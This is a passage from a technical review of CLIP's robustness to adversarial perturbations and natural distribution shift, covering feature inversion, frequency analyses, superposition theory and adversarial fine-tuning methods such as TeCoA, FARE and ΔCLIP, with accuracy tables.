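Applied to CLIP, the hypothesis is that its features stay predictive across many styles of image but that small perturbations can still reverse them. In the notation above, a feature f would satisfy

Eₛ[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for every style s, and E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] < 0

where Eₛ is the average over images of one style, such as photographs or sketches. Neither condition restricts the other. In the two-number example, x₂ could have the same average and scatter in sketches as in photographs, and a change of 0.2 would still reverse it.

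A spurious feature can fail under distribution shift even if small perturbations cannot reverse it. Grass behind a cow is a robust feature by this definition, because changing each pixel value by four steps cannot turn grass into sand. But the feature no longer helps identify a cow standing on a beach. A more varied training distribution can therefore remove some spurious features without making the remaining features harder to reverse. CLIP's training also did not discourage reversible features, since OpenAI altered the training images only by random cropping.

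The hypothesis fits CLIP's scores, but so would other explanations of its vulnerability. More direct evidence comes from studies of the features themselves.

### Generating images from CLIP's features

If a model's score for "magpie" depends mainly on features people see in magpies, maximising that score should produce an image of something like a magpie. This works for adversarially trained classifiers, whose generated images contain recognisable feathers, eyes, fur and noses. Galindo and Faria tried it with CLIP's ViT-B/32 in *Understanding CLIP Robustness* (2022).

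They began with random pixels that had the same average colours and spread as real images of a class, then used projected gradient descent, with a large limit on the total change, to raise CLIP's probability for that class. The loss fell from 3.5 to 0.00003, so the class probability rose from about 3% to more than 99.99%, but the images still looked like noise. In a second test, they replaced a 60 × 60 patch of a photograph with its average colour and searched for the most probable repair. CLIP's loss fell from 3.8 to 0.0002, but the patch showed only faint squiggles, whereas a robust model had produced plausible content.

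Galindo and Faria concluded that CLIP lacks robust features and that a model therefore doesn't need them to withstand natural distribution shift. That goes further than their evidence, which is a visual inspection of images from one model. The optimiser that generates these images makes whatever changes raise the score fastest. In the two-number example, the classifier gives x₂ forty times the weight of x₁, so an optimiser would mostly raise x₂ even though the classifier also uses x₁. Noisy images therefore show that non-robust features are the quickest way to raise CLIP's score, but CLIP may also have robust ones.

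Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, compared ordinary and adversarially fine-tuned versions of the same CLIP models. In feature inversion, they take the embedding of a photograph, start from a noisy grey image, and change it until its embedding is as close as possible to the photograph's:

maximise over x̂: cos(f(x̂), f(x))

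where f is the image encoder, x the photograph and x̂ the image under construction. The ordinary CLIP model produced noise. The model fine-tuned with FARE, the method that uses no text, gave recognisable reconstructions with the right subject, colours and layout, and even small pieces of text. Different starting points gave versions that differed mainly in details such as a small shift or a mirror image. Searching for an image to match a text prompt gave the same contrast.

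Croce and colleagues also got recognisable images from ordinary CLIP by using an earlier method that optimises many altered copies of an image together, though the fine-tuned models' images were clearly better. Noise that raises the score for one copy probably doesn't raise it for the others, so the optimisation has to use features that work across the copies. This suggests that ordinary CLIP has learned features that correspond to what people see, as well as others that are easier for an attacker to exploit.

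The fine-tuned models also match human judgments of image similarity more closely. In the NIGHTS dataset, people chose which of two images was more similar to a third. An ordinary CLIP model with a ConvNeXt encoder, a modern convolutional design, matched the human choice 87.2% of the time, compared with 90.6% for its FARE fine-tuned version and 92.3% for its TeCoA version. Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training emphasises robust features, which are closer to meaning, and suppresses the others. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, so this improvement gives their explanation some support.

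### Which frequencies an attack uses

An image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture and form broad areas of light and shade, while high-frequency waves form fine detail. If CLIP's non-robust features were all fine detail, a developer could defend it by blurring the input images.

Galindo and Faria added waves of different frequencies, one at a time and at the same strength, to test images from CIFAR-10 and 100 ImageNet classes, and measured the error rate at each frequency. They compared CLIP's ViT-B/32 with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 of about the same accuracy. CLIP made more errors than the ResNet on low-frequency waves and fewer on high-frequency ones. They suggested that robustness to natural shift may be linked to relying on low-frequency information. But the two models also differ in architecture, so the transformer design, rather than CLIP's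 training, could explain the result.

In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached an apparently opposite result, that attacks on CLIP depend on middle and high frequencies. They progressively removed fine detail from 1,000 ImageNet images and measured how far each embedding moved. The embeddings of unaltered photographs and photographs with random noise changed gradually, while those of adversarially perturbed photographs changed abruptly, even at a budget of 1/255. In a second test, an attack restricted to low frequencies needed a budget of 16/255, which left visible ripples, to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack at 2/255.

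The two findings don't conflict, for several reasons:

- Galindo and Faria compared CLIP with a ResNet, and Nie and colleagues compared frequencies within CLIP. CLIP can be more sensitive to slow waves than a ResNet is and still be most sensitive to fine ones.
- Galindo and Faria added fixed waves without regard to the model, which makes them a kind of common corruption. Nie and colleagues computed the most damaging pattern for each image.
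- The two studies use "high frequency" for different ranges. The ImageNet waves in the 2022 study had at most about 31 cycles across the image in each direction, and CIFAR-10's 32-pixel images can't show more than 16. Nie and colleagues give 0 to 30 as an example of a low-frequency band. If both count cycles across the image, nearly everything that Galindo and Faria tested falls in the range that the later study calls low.

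CLIP's bias toward high frequencies may also be weaker than it appears. Nie and colleagues report that about 90% of the gradient's energy lies in middle and high frequencies for three CLIP encoders that take 224-pixel images, and 95% for one that takes 336-pixel images. But most frequencies in an image are middle or high. They don't say where the low band ends in this comparison. If it ends at a radius of 40, the setting they use for the blur in their defence, it contains only 10% of all frequencies in a 224-pixel image and 4.5% in a 336-pixel image. A gradient spread evenly over all frequencies would then produce almost exactly the shares they measured.

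The test with restricted attackers is better evidence, but it has a similar complication, because an attacker limited to a few frequencies has fewer directions to search. A band with a radius of 30 contains about 6% of the frequencies, and by Fawzi and colleagues' √(d/m) rule for random subspaces, that alone would raise the required budget about fourfold. The measured increase was eightfold. There is probably some extra sensitivity to fine detail, and much of the rest of the increase could come from having fewer directions to search.

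An attacker can fool CLIP without adding fine detail if other changes are allowed. Nie and colleagues tested an attack that shifts the colours of the whole image according to optimised curves, with no fixed limit on how much each pixel can change. It reduced CLIP's accuracy from 63.9% to 2.2%. Their defence, which uses a blurred copy of the image to correct the embedding, raised accuracy only to 3.7%, because blurring doesn't remove the misleading colours. The same defence reached 57.3% against an adversarial patch in one corner of the image. CLIP's non-robust features therefore aren't confined to one band of frequencies.

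### What marks a model as robust to natural shift

In *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues studied natural shift by examining the embeddings of 39 image encoders. These included CLIP models trained on large web datasets, the same models after fine-tuning on ImageNet, and models trained only on ImageNet. They also included the CLIP models that Fang and colleagues trained on ImageNet-Captions. These last models have no effective robustness.

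Many of the robust CLIP models had outlier features, meaning a few components of the embedding that are far larger than the rest. Crabbé and colleagues detected these with kurtosis, a measure of how extreme the largest values are:

kurtosis = average over images of (1/d) Σᵢ ((hᵢ − μ) / σ)⁴

Here h is the embedding of one image, d its number of components, and μ and σ the mean and standard deviation of those components. Normally distributed components give a kurtosis of 3. If one component out of 512 is 20 times the typical size of the others, the kurtosis is about 100. The non-robust models all had a kurtosis of about 3. When the team averaged the weights of a zero-shot model and its fine-tuned version in different proportions, kurtosis closely tracked effective robustness.

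Every model with outlier features was robust to natural shift, but some robust models had none, and fine-tuned models lost their outlier features while keeping part of their robustness. Crabbé and colleagues suspect that large, varied training sets produce both the outlier features and the robustness. Developers could still use kurtosis as a quick check for robustness, because measuring it requires no test images of sketches or artwork.

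They also counted the concepts each embedding represents, using Broden, a collection of 63,305 images showing 1,197 concepts such as "street", "headboard" and "swirly". For each direction the classifier uses, they checked whether an image's position along it reliably separated images with a concept from images without it. Robust CLIP models represented many more concepts than ImageNet-trained or fine-tuned models did. But so did two of the three non-robust CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions, so the number of concepts doesn't indicate robustness. The third, which had Flickr tags added to its captions, represented barely more concepts than an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, so the count seems to depend on the text a model learns from.

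In OpenAI's two ViT-B models, the direction with the most influence on classification responded most clearly to "meshed", "flecked" and "perforated". After fine-tuning, the corresponding directions responded to concrete scenes such as a tennis court. The main comparisons cover natural shift, not attacks, so they don't show whether outlier features make CLIP easier or harder to fool.

A single direction in CLIP's embedding usually responds to several concepts, which bears indirectly on adversarial perturbation. The average ranges from 3 concepts in OpenAI's ResNet-50 to 16 in a ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B. Some of these concepts may be related to each other, but Crabbé and colleagues take the overlap as a sign that the models store many concepts in the same space.

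### Superposition

Superposition is the representation of more features than a network layer has dimensions, so that features overlap. Suppose that a layer represents M features, each as a direction vᵢ of length 1, and that feature i is present to the degree aᵢ. The layer's output is h = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, and a later layer reads feature j by projecting h onto its direction:

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ over i ≠ j of aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

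The sum on the right is interference from the other features. If there are as many dimensions as features, all the directions can be perpendicular and the interference is zero. With more features than dimensions, the interference can't always be zero. Networks can tolerate it because only a few features are present in any one picture, so it is usually small. But an attacker can create pictures in which many features are slightly present at once, in a combination that never occurs naturally.

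A small calculation shows how overlap brings classes closer together. Let t₁ and t₂ be the directions of two classes, each of length 1, with cosine c between them, and let the image embedding lie exactly on t₁. The label changes once the embedding is closer to t₂. The shortest way there is along t₂ − t₁, which has length √(2 − 2c), and the gap in score to close is 1 − c. The smallest change that swaps the classes is therefore

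(1 − c) / √(2 − 2c) = √((1 − c) / 2)

This is 0.71 for perpendicular directions (c = 0), 0.59 for c = 0.31 and 0.32 for c = 0.8. Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions. Five classes spaced evenly around a circle are 72° apart, so neighbours have a cosine of 0.31. With ten classes, the cosine is about 0.8.

The shorter distance is only part of the problem. Suppose that an image consists of five numbers, the evidence for magpie, crow, frog, ship and truck, and that the correct class is whichever has the most evidence. A network compresses these numbers into two dimensions, with the five classes spaced around the circle in that order. For a picture with evidence 1 for magpie and 0 for everything else, magpie scores 1 and crow 0.31. The attacker may change each number by the same small amount:

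- If each class has its own dimension, the attacker has to lower magpie and raise crow by 0.5. At that point the evidence really is tied, so the network has made no mistake.
- In the compressed network, it is enough to lower magpie by 0.28 and raise both crow and frog by 0.28. Crow then scores 0.59 and magpie 0.58, although the evidence is still 0.72 for magpie and 0.28 for crow.

The second attack needs only a small perturbation because of the change to the frog feature. The frog direction points away from the magpie direction and partly towards the crow direction, so evidence for a frog counts against magpie and in favour of crow. Someone looking only at the input would see no reason for a hint of frog to change the classification from magpie to crow.

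### Why embedding distance is not pixel distance

The distances 0.71, 0.59 and 0.32 are measured in the embedding space, while a perturbation budget limits changes to pixels. The encoder maps pixels to embeddings and amplifies some pixel changes much more than others. A perturbation that changes all 150,528 numbers of an image by 4/255 has a length of about 6.1 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Random noise of that length moves the embedding little, but an optimised perturbation of the same length can move it across a class boundary.

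Two pictures can also be far apart in pixels but close in the embedding. A photograph and a sketch of a magpie share almost no pixel values, but CLIP is useful because it places them near the same description. Contrastive training brings such pictures together, but it does nothing to keep a photograph close to a slightly altered copy of itself, because no altered copies appear in training. Ilyas and colleagues analysed the same mismatch between two measures of distance, using a simple classifier rather than CLIP's encoder.

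Real CLIP embeddings also start much nearer to the boundary than the calculation assumes, because image embeddings don't lie on the text directions. For example, an image might have a similarity of 0.28 to the right description and 0.25 to a wrong one. If the two descriptions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the image's embedding is 0.03 / 0.63, or about 0.05, from the boundary, compared with the 0.32 above.

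A shortage of dimensions may not explain why CLIP's classes are so close together. The ConvNeXt encoder that Croce and colleagues used has a 640-dimensional embedding, fewer dimensions than ImageNet's 1,000 classes. But 1,000 directions fit into 640 dimensions with cosines of only about 0.02 on average, which would leave the distance at 0.70. Class descriptions with much higher cosines probably overlap because the classes are related or the prompts share most of their words. Superposition could still matter for the far larger number of features inside the encoder.

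### Experiments on superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy models that compress 100 input features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. These models pack more features into each dimension when features are rarer in the training data, so the researchers controlled superposition by changing how often features occurred. Models with more superposition were more vulnerable to attack, except for a dip in vulnerability where features paired up in opposite directions. For attacks built directly from the model's weights, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99.

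They then reversed the experiment and trained the toy models on perturbed inputs. The resulting models were more robust and had less superposition, and their features overlapped about half as much on average as those of the ordinary models. Some were more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

Gorton and Lewis could run only the second experiment on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, because researchers can't directly set the level of superposition in a real network. They measured superposition indirectly with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that tries to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features and should do worse when more features overlap. Its errors were smaller on adversarially trained ResNet-18s than on the ordinary one. In the last stage of the network, an unaltered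 image activated 126 features on average and an image attacked with projected gradient descent activated 351, though a weaker single-step attack hardly changed the number. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that robust models could be easier to reconstruct for some other reason, although they couldn't think of one, and that superposition may be only one of several causes of adversarial vulnerability.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, asked whether the overlaps predict the exact perturbation that an attack finds. They trained small linear networks on an evidence task like the one above, with W as the matrix that compresses the input and w₁ and w₂ as the directions of the right and wrong classes. For a limit on the total length of the perturbation, they prove that the best one is proportional to

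Wᵀ(w₂ − w₁)

The predicted perturbation therefore changes each input in proportion to how far that input's direction points from the right class towards the wrong one, which is why frog evidence was useful against the magpie. Perturbations found by projected gradient descent had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with this prediction for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random perturbations had a similarity of about 0.

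Their account of transfer resembles the one based on non-robust features. The share of perturbations that transferred from one network to another rose from 5% to 98% as the two networks' features became more similarly arranged. Nie and colleagues review attacks in which perturbations computed on CLIP also mislead closed-source models, which suggests that separately trained encoders share at least some features.

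Stevinson and colleagues also trained Vision Transformers on four small image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, with a narrow layer before the classifier to force the classes to overlap. They report that successful attacks on these models had the structure their theory predicts. In another version, they left out the narrow layer and relied on weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, which also reduced the number of dimensions the model used.

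They describe superposition as sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. For example, the linear classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues used to separate handwritten 3s from 7s has a single direction and so nothing to superpose, yet small changes across many pixels fooled it. Superposition and non-robust features may also be two descriptions of the same vulnerability, one in terms of the network and the other in terms of the data. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the mislabelled-image experiment works because a perturbation activates combinations of features that are useful on ordinary images.

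Neither team's experiments involve CLIP. The nearest evidence is the overlapping concepts that Crabbé and colleagues counted, which fit the idea that CLIP's wide range of concepts causes more interference. RoZ reports a result that also fits this idea: smaller perturbations are enough to fool CLIP's ResNet-50 than the ImageNet-trained version, although part of that difference comes from CLIP's lower accuracy. However, ImageNet-trained models represent fewer concepts and still lose nearly all their accuracy under attack, so the number of concepts can at most affect how small the perturbation needs to be. Researchers could repeat the ResNet-18 experiment on CLIP, because adversarially fine-tuned versions of several CLIP encoders already exist. If sparse autoencoders reconstructed those versions no better than the originals, superposition would be a less likely explanation for CLIP's vulnerability.

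## What happens to one kind of robustness when the other is trained

If the two kinds of robustness have separate causes, researchers should be able to raise either one without the other. Training on varied web images does this in one direction, since it makes CLIP accurate on sketches and leaves its robust accuracy at zero. Adversarial training, which means training or fine-tuning a model on images perturbed to fool it, allows the opposite test. At each training step, projected gradient descent looks for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most, and the training algorithm then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. Training therefore looks for the weights θ that solve

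min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

where x is an image, y its label, L the loss and E the average over the training set. The attack starts again from the current weights at every step, so the perturbations change as the model does. This is expensive, because an attack with ten rounds needs ten extra passes through the network for each image.

### Robustness techniques on 204 ImageNet models

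The 2020 testbed of Taori and colleagues included 86 models trained with some technique meant to improve robustness and 30 trained on far more data than ImageNet's standard training set. To judge a technique, they used relative robustness as well as effective robustness:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

Here f is a model without the technique, f′ is the same model with it, and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted images. A useful technique should raise both measures, because a model can gain effective robustness just by becoming less accurate on ordinary images.

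Training on more diverse data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and its effect on ImageNet-V2 was small. The best result came from a model trained on Google's JFT collection of 300 million images, which narrowed the drop in accuracy from 8.6 points to 7.5. A ResNet-101 trained on the same collection had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. Training on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet, or on fewer of its classes, also left effective robustness unchanged.

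Robustness to altered images at best weakly predicted natural robustness, as the correlations with ImageNet-V2 given earlier show. Some individual tests were better predictors. For example, accuracy on brightened or blurred images correlated with accuracy on several natural shifts. But models trained on brightened or blurred images had no substantial effective robustness, so the correlation did not give developers a way to improve natural robustness.

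Adversarial training did affect robustness to some natural shifts. On the two collections of video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50s had an average relative robustness of −8.5 and −0.7 points, so the ordinary models still labelled more of the difficult frames correctly.

The clearest exception is on ImageNet-R. One adversarially trained model with layers that smooth the network's internal activity reached an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7, meaning it recognised artwork more accurately than its undefended version. If the undefended version lay on the baseline, only 5.7 of the 22.7 points came from higher accuracy on artwork. The other 17 came from lower accuracy on ordinary photographs, which lowers the accuracy the baseline predicts on artwork.

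### Why resisting attacks can increase reliance on the background

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) explain how adversarial training could harm natural robustness in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*. Their model is a linear regression that predicts a number y from core and spurious features, although y depends only on the core features.

The result depends on how the budget limits the attacker. An ℓ∞ budget, the kind in the attacks on CLIP described so far, limits the change to any single number. An ℓ2 budget limits the total length of the perturbation. If the prediction is off by r on an unaltered input, the worst perturbation raises the error to |r| + ε‖θ‖. For an ℓ∞ budget, ‖θ‖ is the sum of the absolute weights, and for an ℓ2 budget it is the length of the weight vector. Moayeri and colleagues show that for normally distributed data the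 average squared error under attack is

(1 − 2/π)σ² + (√(2/π) · σ + ε‖θ‖)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the model's error on unaltered inputs. With ε = 0 this is the ordinary squared error, σ². As ε grows, training increasingly favours small weights over accurate predictions.

Suppose that an image has one number for the cow and one for the grass, and that the two are always equal in training. A model with a weight of 1 on the cow then makes the same predictions in training as a model with a weight of ½ on each. The weight vectors have lengths 1 and 0.71, so an ℓ2 attacker does 29% less damage to the model that also uses the grass. The attacker can put the whole perturbation on the cow if the model uses only the cow, but has to divide it if the model uses both. An ℓ∞ attacker can change both numbers by the full ε, and the absolute weights add up to 1 in both models, so the damage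 is the same and ℓ∞ training doesn't favor using the grass.

That changes if the spurious feature is larger. If the grass number is always three times the cow number, a weight of ⅓ on the grass alone gives the same predictions, and the ℓ∞ attacker can change the output only a third as much. Grass in a real photograph is large in this sense.

Moayeri and colleagues calculated the best weights for an example with two core and three spurious features. Larger ℓ2 budgets shifted weight onto the spurious features, but larger ℓ∞ budgets did so only when the spurious features had a larger scale than the core ones. When they changed the correlation between core and spurious features at test time, models that could use all five features lost more accuracy than models restricted to the core ones. The theory assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, which is rarely true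 of photographs.

### Tests on twenty adversarially trained models

They also tested twenty ResNets trained adversarially on ImageNet, with two network sizes, both kinds of budget and five budget sizes for each. Two of their five test datasets contain objects pasted onto other backgrounds. In ImageNet-9, the new background comes from another picture of either the same class or a random class. Nine of the ten ℓ2-trained models lost more accuracy than the ordinary models when the backgrounds came from random classes. An ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 with a budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50. On Waterbirds, for which they retrained only the final layer, the accuracy gap between birds on usual and unusual backgrounds was larger for all ten ℓ2-trained models than for the ordinary ones.

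For ℓ∞ training, five of ten models had a larger gap on ImageNet-9 and six of ten on Waterbirds, which could be due to chance. Using two datasets that mark where the object is in each picture, Moayeri and colleagues added noise to the object or to its surroundings and compared the losses in accuracy. After ℓ2 training, models became relatively less sensitive to the object on both datasets. After ℓ∞ training, this happened only on RIVAL10, which has ten broad classes, and not on Salient ImageNet-1M, which has a thousand. The evidence of a trade-off is therefore much stronger for ℓ2 training than for the ℓ∞ training that researchers usually apply to CLIP.

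The fifth dataset is ObjectNet, which has unusual backgrounds and viewpoints. The adversarially trained models kept a smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy on it than the ordinary models did. On ImageNet-C, whose noise and blur leave the background in place, the two groups kept about the same share. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that adversarial training hurts robustness to a shift only when the shift breaks spurious correlations. But less accurate models often keep a smaller share even without adversarial training. Under the invented baseline from earlier, logit(β(x)) = logit(x) − 1, a standard model keeps 74% of its accuracy under shift if it starts at 80%, and 49% if it starts at 40%. Adversarially trained models are less accurate on ImageNet, so part of the ObjectNet result could come from their lower accuracy.

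In the last experiment, they tinted most CIFAR-10 images in five classes red and most in the other five green. The more consistently the tint matched the class, the more accurate the trained model was under attack, as long as the test images had the same tints. A spurious feature can therefore protect a model against perturbations. This contradicts the idea that adversarial vulnerability always comes from spurious features, though some may still contribute to it.

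### Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP

Training CLIP from scratch costs so much that most researchers start from OpenAI's weights and continue training on perturbed ImageNet photographs. Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training. According to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), standard adversarial training destroys CLIP's zero-shot ability because it breaks the link between images and text. TeCoA keeps that link by using the text embeddings as the classifier. Its loss is

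max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of −log( exp(cos(f(x + δ), t_y)) / Σₖ exp(cos(f(x + δ), tₖ)) )

where f is the image encoder, tₖ the text embedding for class k, and y the correct class. Minimising it moves the perturbed image towards the right description and away from the others. Mao and colleagues reported an average gain of more than 31 points in robustness over CLIP on ImageNet and fifteen other datasets. They trained with a small budget of 1/255 and a two-step attack, as Waseda and colleagues point out.

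*Robust CLIP* introduced FARE, the method that uses no text, in 2024. If f₀ is the original image encoder, the loss is

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖²

FARE trains CLIP to keep the embedding of a perturbed image close to the embedding that the original CLIP gave the unaltered image. This loss doesn't depend on any text, whereas TeCoA's loss uses only the descriptions of ImageNet's classes, so fine-tuning with TeCoA can distort how images relate to other descriptions.

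*Robust CLIP* also proves that if fine-tuning moves an image embedding by a fraction r of its length, its cosine similarity to any text changes by at most 2r. If an image has a similarity of 0.28 to the right description and 0.25 to a wrong one, the theorem guarantees the same label only when r is below 0.75%, so that neither similarity can move by 0.015. The guarantee covers only very small movements, so any loss of accuracy has to be measured by testing.

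The team fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-L/14 with each loss for two passes through ImageNet, using a ten-step attack. This took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP originally. The table gives accuracy in percent on unaltered images and under the two AutoAttack methods described earlier. The number after each method's name is the perturbation budget used in its training.

| Model | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet-R, unaltered | ImageNet-R, 2/255 | ImageNet-R, 4/255 | Sketch, unaltered | Sketch, 2/255 | Sketch, 4/255 |
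|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 59.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2 | 80.1 | 58.8 | 36.7 | 58.4 | 45.2 | 32.8 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2 | 85.5 | 56.5 | 25.6 | 59.7 | 38.3 | 22.5 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2 | 74.3 | 59.2 | 41.9 | 54.2 | 43.0 | 34.2 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4 | 80.2 | 61.6 | 40.6 | 56.7 | 41.6 | 30.9 |

Fine-tuning with FARE at 4/255 lowered CLIP's accuracy on unaltered images by 7.7 points on ImageNet-R and 2.9 on sketches. Under an attack that left the original model labelling no images correctly, the fine-tuned model was right on 40.6% of ImageNet-R images and 30.9% of sketches. TeCoA at the same budget lowered accuracy on unaltered images more, by 13.6 points on ImageNet-R and 5.4 on sketches. TeCoA hardly changed CLIP's ImageNet accuracy, so nearly all of the loss on ImageNet-R is a loss of effective robustness.

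The resistance to attack also carried over from photographs to drawings, although ImageNet contains very few drawings. Under the 4/255 attack, FARE kept 47% of its ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, 51% on ImageNet-R and 54% on sketches. It kept only 20% on a dataset of car models, where the classes differ in small details. Average accuracy on unaltered images from thirteen datasets other than ImageNet fell from 73.1% for the original CLIP to 61.1% for FARE and 54.2% for TeCoA, both trained at 4/255.

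### Where the fine-tuned models lose most

Accuracy falls much more on unusual photographs. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested the same fine-tuned models on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, where the original CLIP scored 70.8% and 68.9%. TeCoA at 4/255 scored 19.8% and 39.6%, and FARE scored 23.7% and 43.9%.

The original CLIP, TeCoA at 4/255 and the ImageNet-trained ResNet-101 that Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested all score between 74% and 78% on ImageNet. TeCoA kept 83% of CLIP's lead over the ResNet on sketches and 72% on ImageNet-R, but 23% on ImageNet-A and 9% on ObjectNet. These shares are approximate because two teams ran the tests. Adversarial fine-tuning thus preserved most of CLIP's advantage on drawings but removed most of its advantage on objects in odd positions and places.

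This fits Moayeri and colleagues' account, in which adversarially trained models perform worse when the background stops being a useful clue. But Andreassen and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ImageNet's unaltered photographs also reduces effective robustness, and neither set of results includes a CLIP model fine-tuned that way for comparison. Wang, Xie and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned models overfitted to ImageNet because its images are not diverse enough.

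The perturbations must have caused some of the damage, because it grew with the perturbation budget. FARE scored 40.6% on ImageNet-A when trained at 2/255 and 23.7% when trained at 4/255. Both runs used the same photographs and number of passes, so the stronger perturbations caused the extra 17-point loss. On ObjectNet, they lowered FARE's score by a further 9.5 points and TeCoA's by a further 8.

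Much of the later work on fine-tuning tries to limit how far the model moves from the original CLIP. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes several versions. PMG-AFT keeps the class probabilities close to the original model's, while FARE keeps the embeddings close. AdvFLYP does both and fine-tunes on captioned web images instead of ImageNet. The paper's own method uses the original text encoder to set a separate limit for each image. Another method, TGA-ZSR, guides the model's attention. Waseda and colleagues note that it was trained only on TinyImageNet (100,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels) and that the same setup works less well on ImageNet. Their own caption-guided method gains a few points at most.

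### Adversarial training on web-scale data

Fine-tuning starts from an encoder that already depends on non-robust features, and it uses a narrow set of photographs. Two projects instead trained on perturbed web images from the start, which takes even more computation. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) cite an estimate that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

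AdvXL saves computation by training first on 112 × 112 pixel images with one-step attacks, then for a shorter time on 224 × 224 pixel images with three-step attacks. A ViT-B/16 trained this way on ImageNet reached 73.0% accuracy on unaltered images and 52.5% under a twenty-step attack. Training on full-size images throughout gave 75.5% and 54.5%, but took about four times the computation. For web images, which have captions but no labels, AdvXL uses CLIP's contrastive loss with a frozen text encoder from an existing CLIP-type model.

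The largest AdvXL model, from Wang, Li and colleagues, has a billion parameters and was trained on DataComp-1B, a set of about 1.3 billion captioned web images. On ImageNet, its accuracy was 83.9% on unaltered images and 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255, which was 11.4 points above the previous record. Although it was trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations, it also scored 70.4% under ℓ2 attacks and 46.7% under ℓ1 attacks. All these scores are for ImageNet photographs, so they don't show whether the model also resists natural shift.

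*Double Visual Defense* tests both kinds of robustness on the same model, ΔCLIP, a ViT-H/14 larger than any CLIP model OpenAI released in 2021. ΔCLIP also trained on DataComp-1B, with half of the captions written by a model, and used an extra loss for generating captions. Its text encoder trained first on unaltered data and then stayed frozen. The image encoder trained on adversarial images in three stages, each with larger images and more attack steps than the last, for a total of about 5.8 billion samples. The last stage used a perturbation budget of 8/255.

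The table gives accuracy in percent on unaltered images and, after the slash, under attack at 4/255. The figures after the slash come from 1,000 images per dataset, so their sampling error is up to about 3 points either way. The OpenAI and ΔCLIP models in the table take 336-pixel images.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 76.6 / 0 | 89.1 / 0 | 61.0 / 0 | 77.5 / 0 | 71.7 / 0 |
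| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 (LAION-400M) | 72.8 / – | 84.9 / – | 59.6 / – | 46.5 / – | 59.9 / – |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 74.9 / 42.5 | 74.4 / 41.9 | 54.2 / 34.3 | 19.8 / 3.0 | 39.6 / 13.1 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.8 / 35.4 | 80.2 / 40.7 | 56.7 / 30.9 | 23.7 / 2.6 | 43.9 / 9.7 |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8 / 60.0 | 91.3 / 81.5 | 68.3 / 57.4 | 46.1 / 21.6 | 63.3 / 42.9 |

One model can therefore have both kinds of robustness. ΔCLIP correctly labels 81.5% of ImageNet-R images under attack, slightly more than FARE does on the same images unaltered. On attacked sketches, its accuracy is within 4 points of that of OpenAI's model on unaltered sketches. On unaltered ObjectNet images, it is nearly 20 points more accurate than FARE.

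It is harder to say how much this reduced ordinary accuracy. Wang, Xie and colleagues describe the loss as little to none, but they compare ΔCLIP with smaller models trained on different data. The right comparison would be a ViT-H/14 trained the same way without perturbations, which their results don't include. Such a model would probably be more accurate than ΔCLIP, whose ImageNet score is about 2 points below that of OpenAI's smaller model.

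ΔCLIP trails OpenAI's model by 31 points on unaltered ImageNet-A images. Wang, Xie and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI's private training data, and OpenCLIP's score of 46.5%, close to ΔCLIP's, supports their explanation. ΔCLIP also does poorly on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes, where it scores 37.8% on unaltered images and 5.0% under attack. OpenAI's model scores 61.4% on the unaltered images.

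The same team connected ΔCLIP to a language model to answer questions about images, and continued adversarial training on the whole system. When they attacked it with perturbations of up to 16/255 to make it produce a chosen sentence, parts of that sentence appeared as writing in the perturbed images. Because the system no longer responded to faint perturbations, the attack seems to have used a feature that people can also see. Adversarial training of the same kind of system with an undefended CLIP encoder failed completely, which suggests that the encoder has to be robust first.

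### Does training data explain both kinds of robustness?

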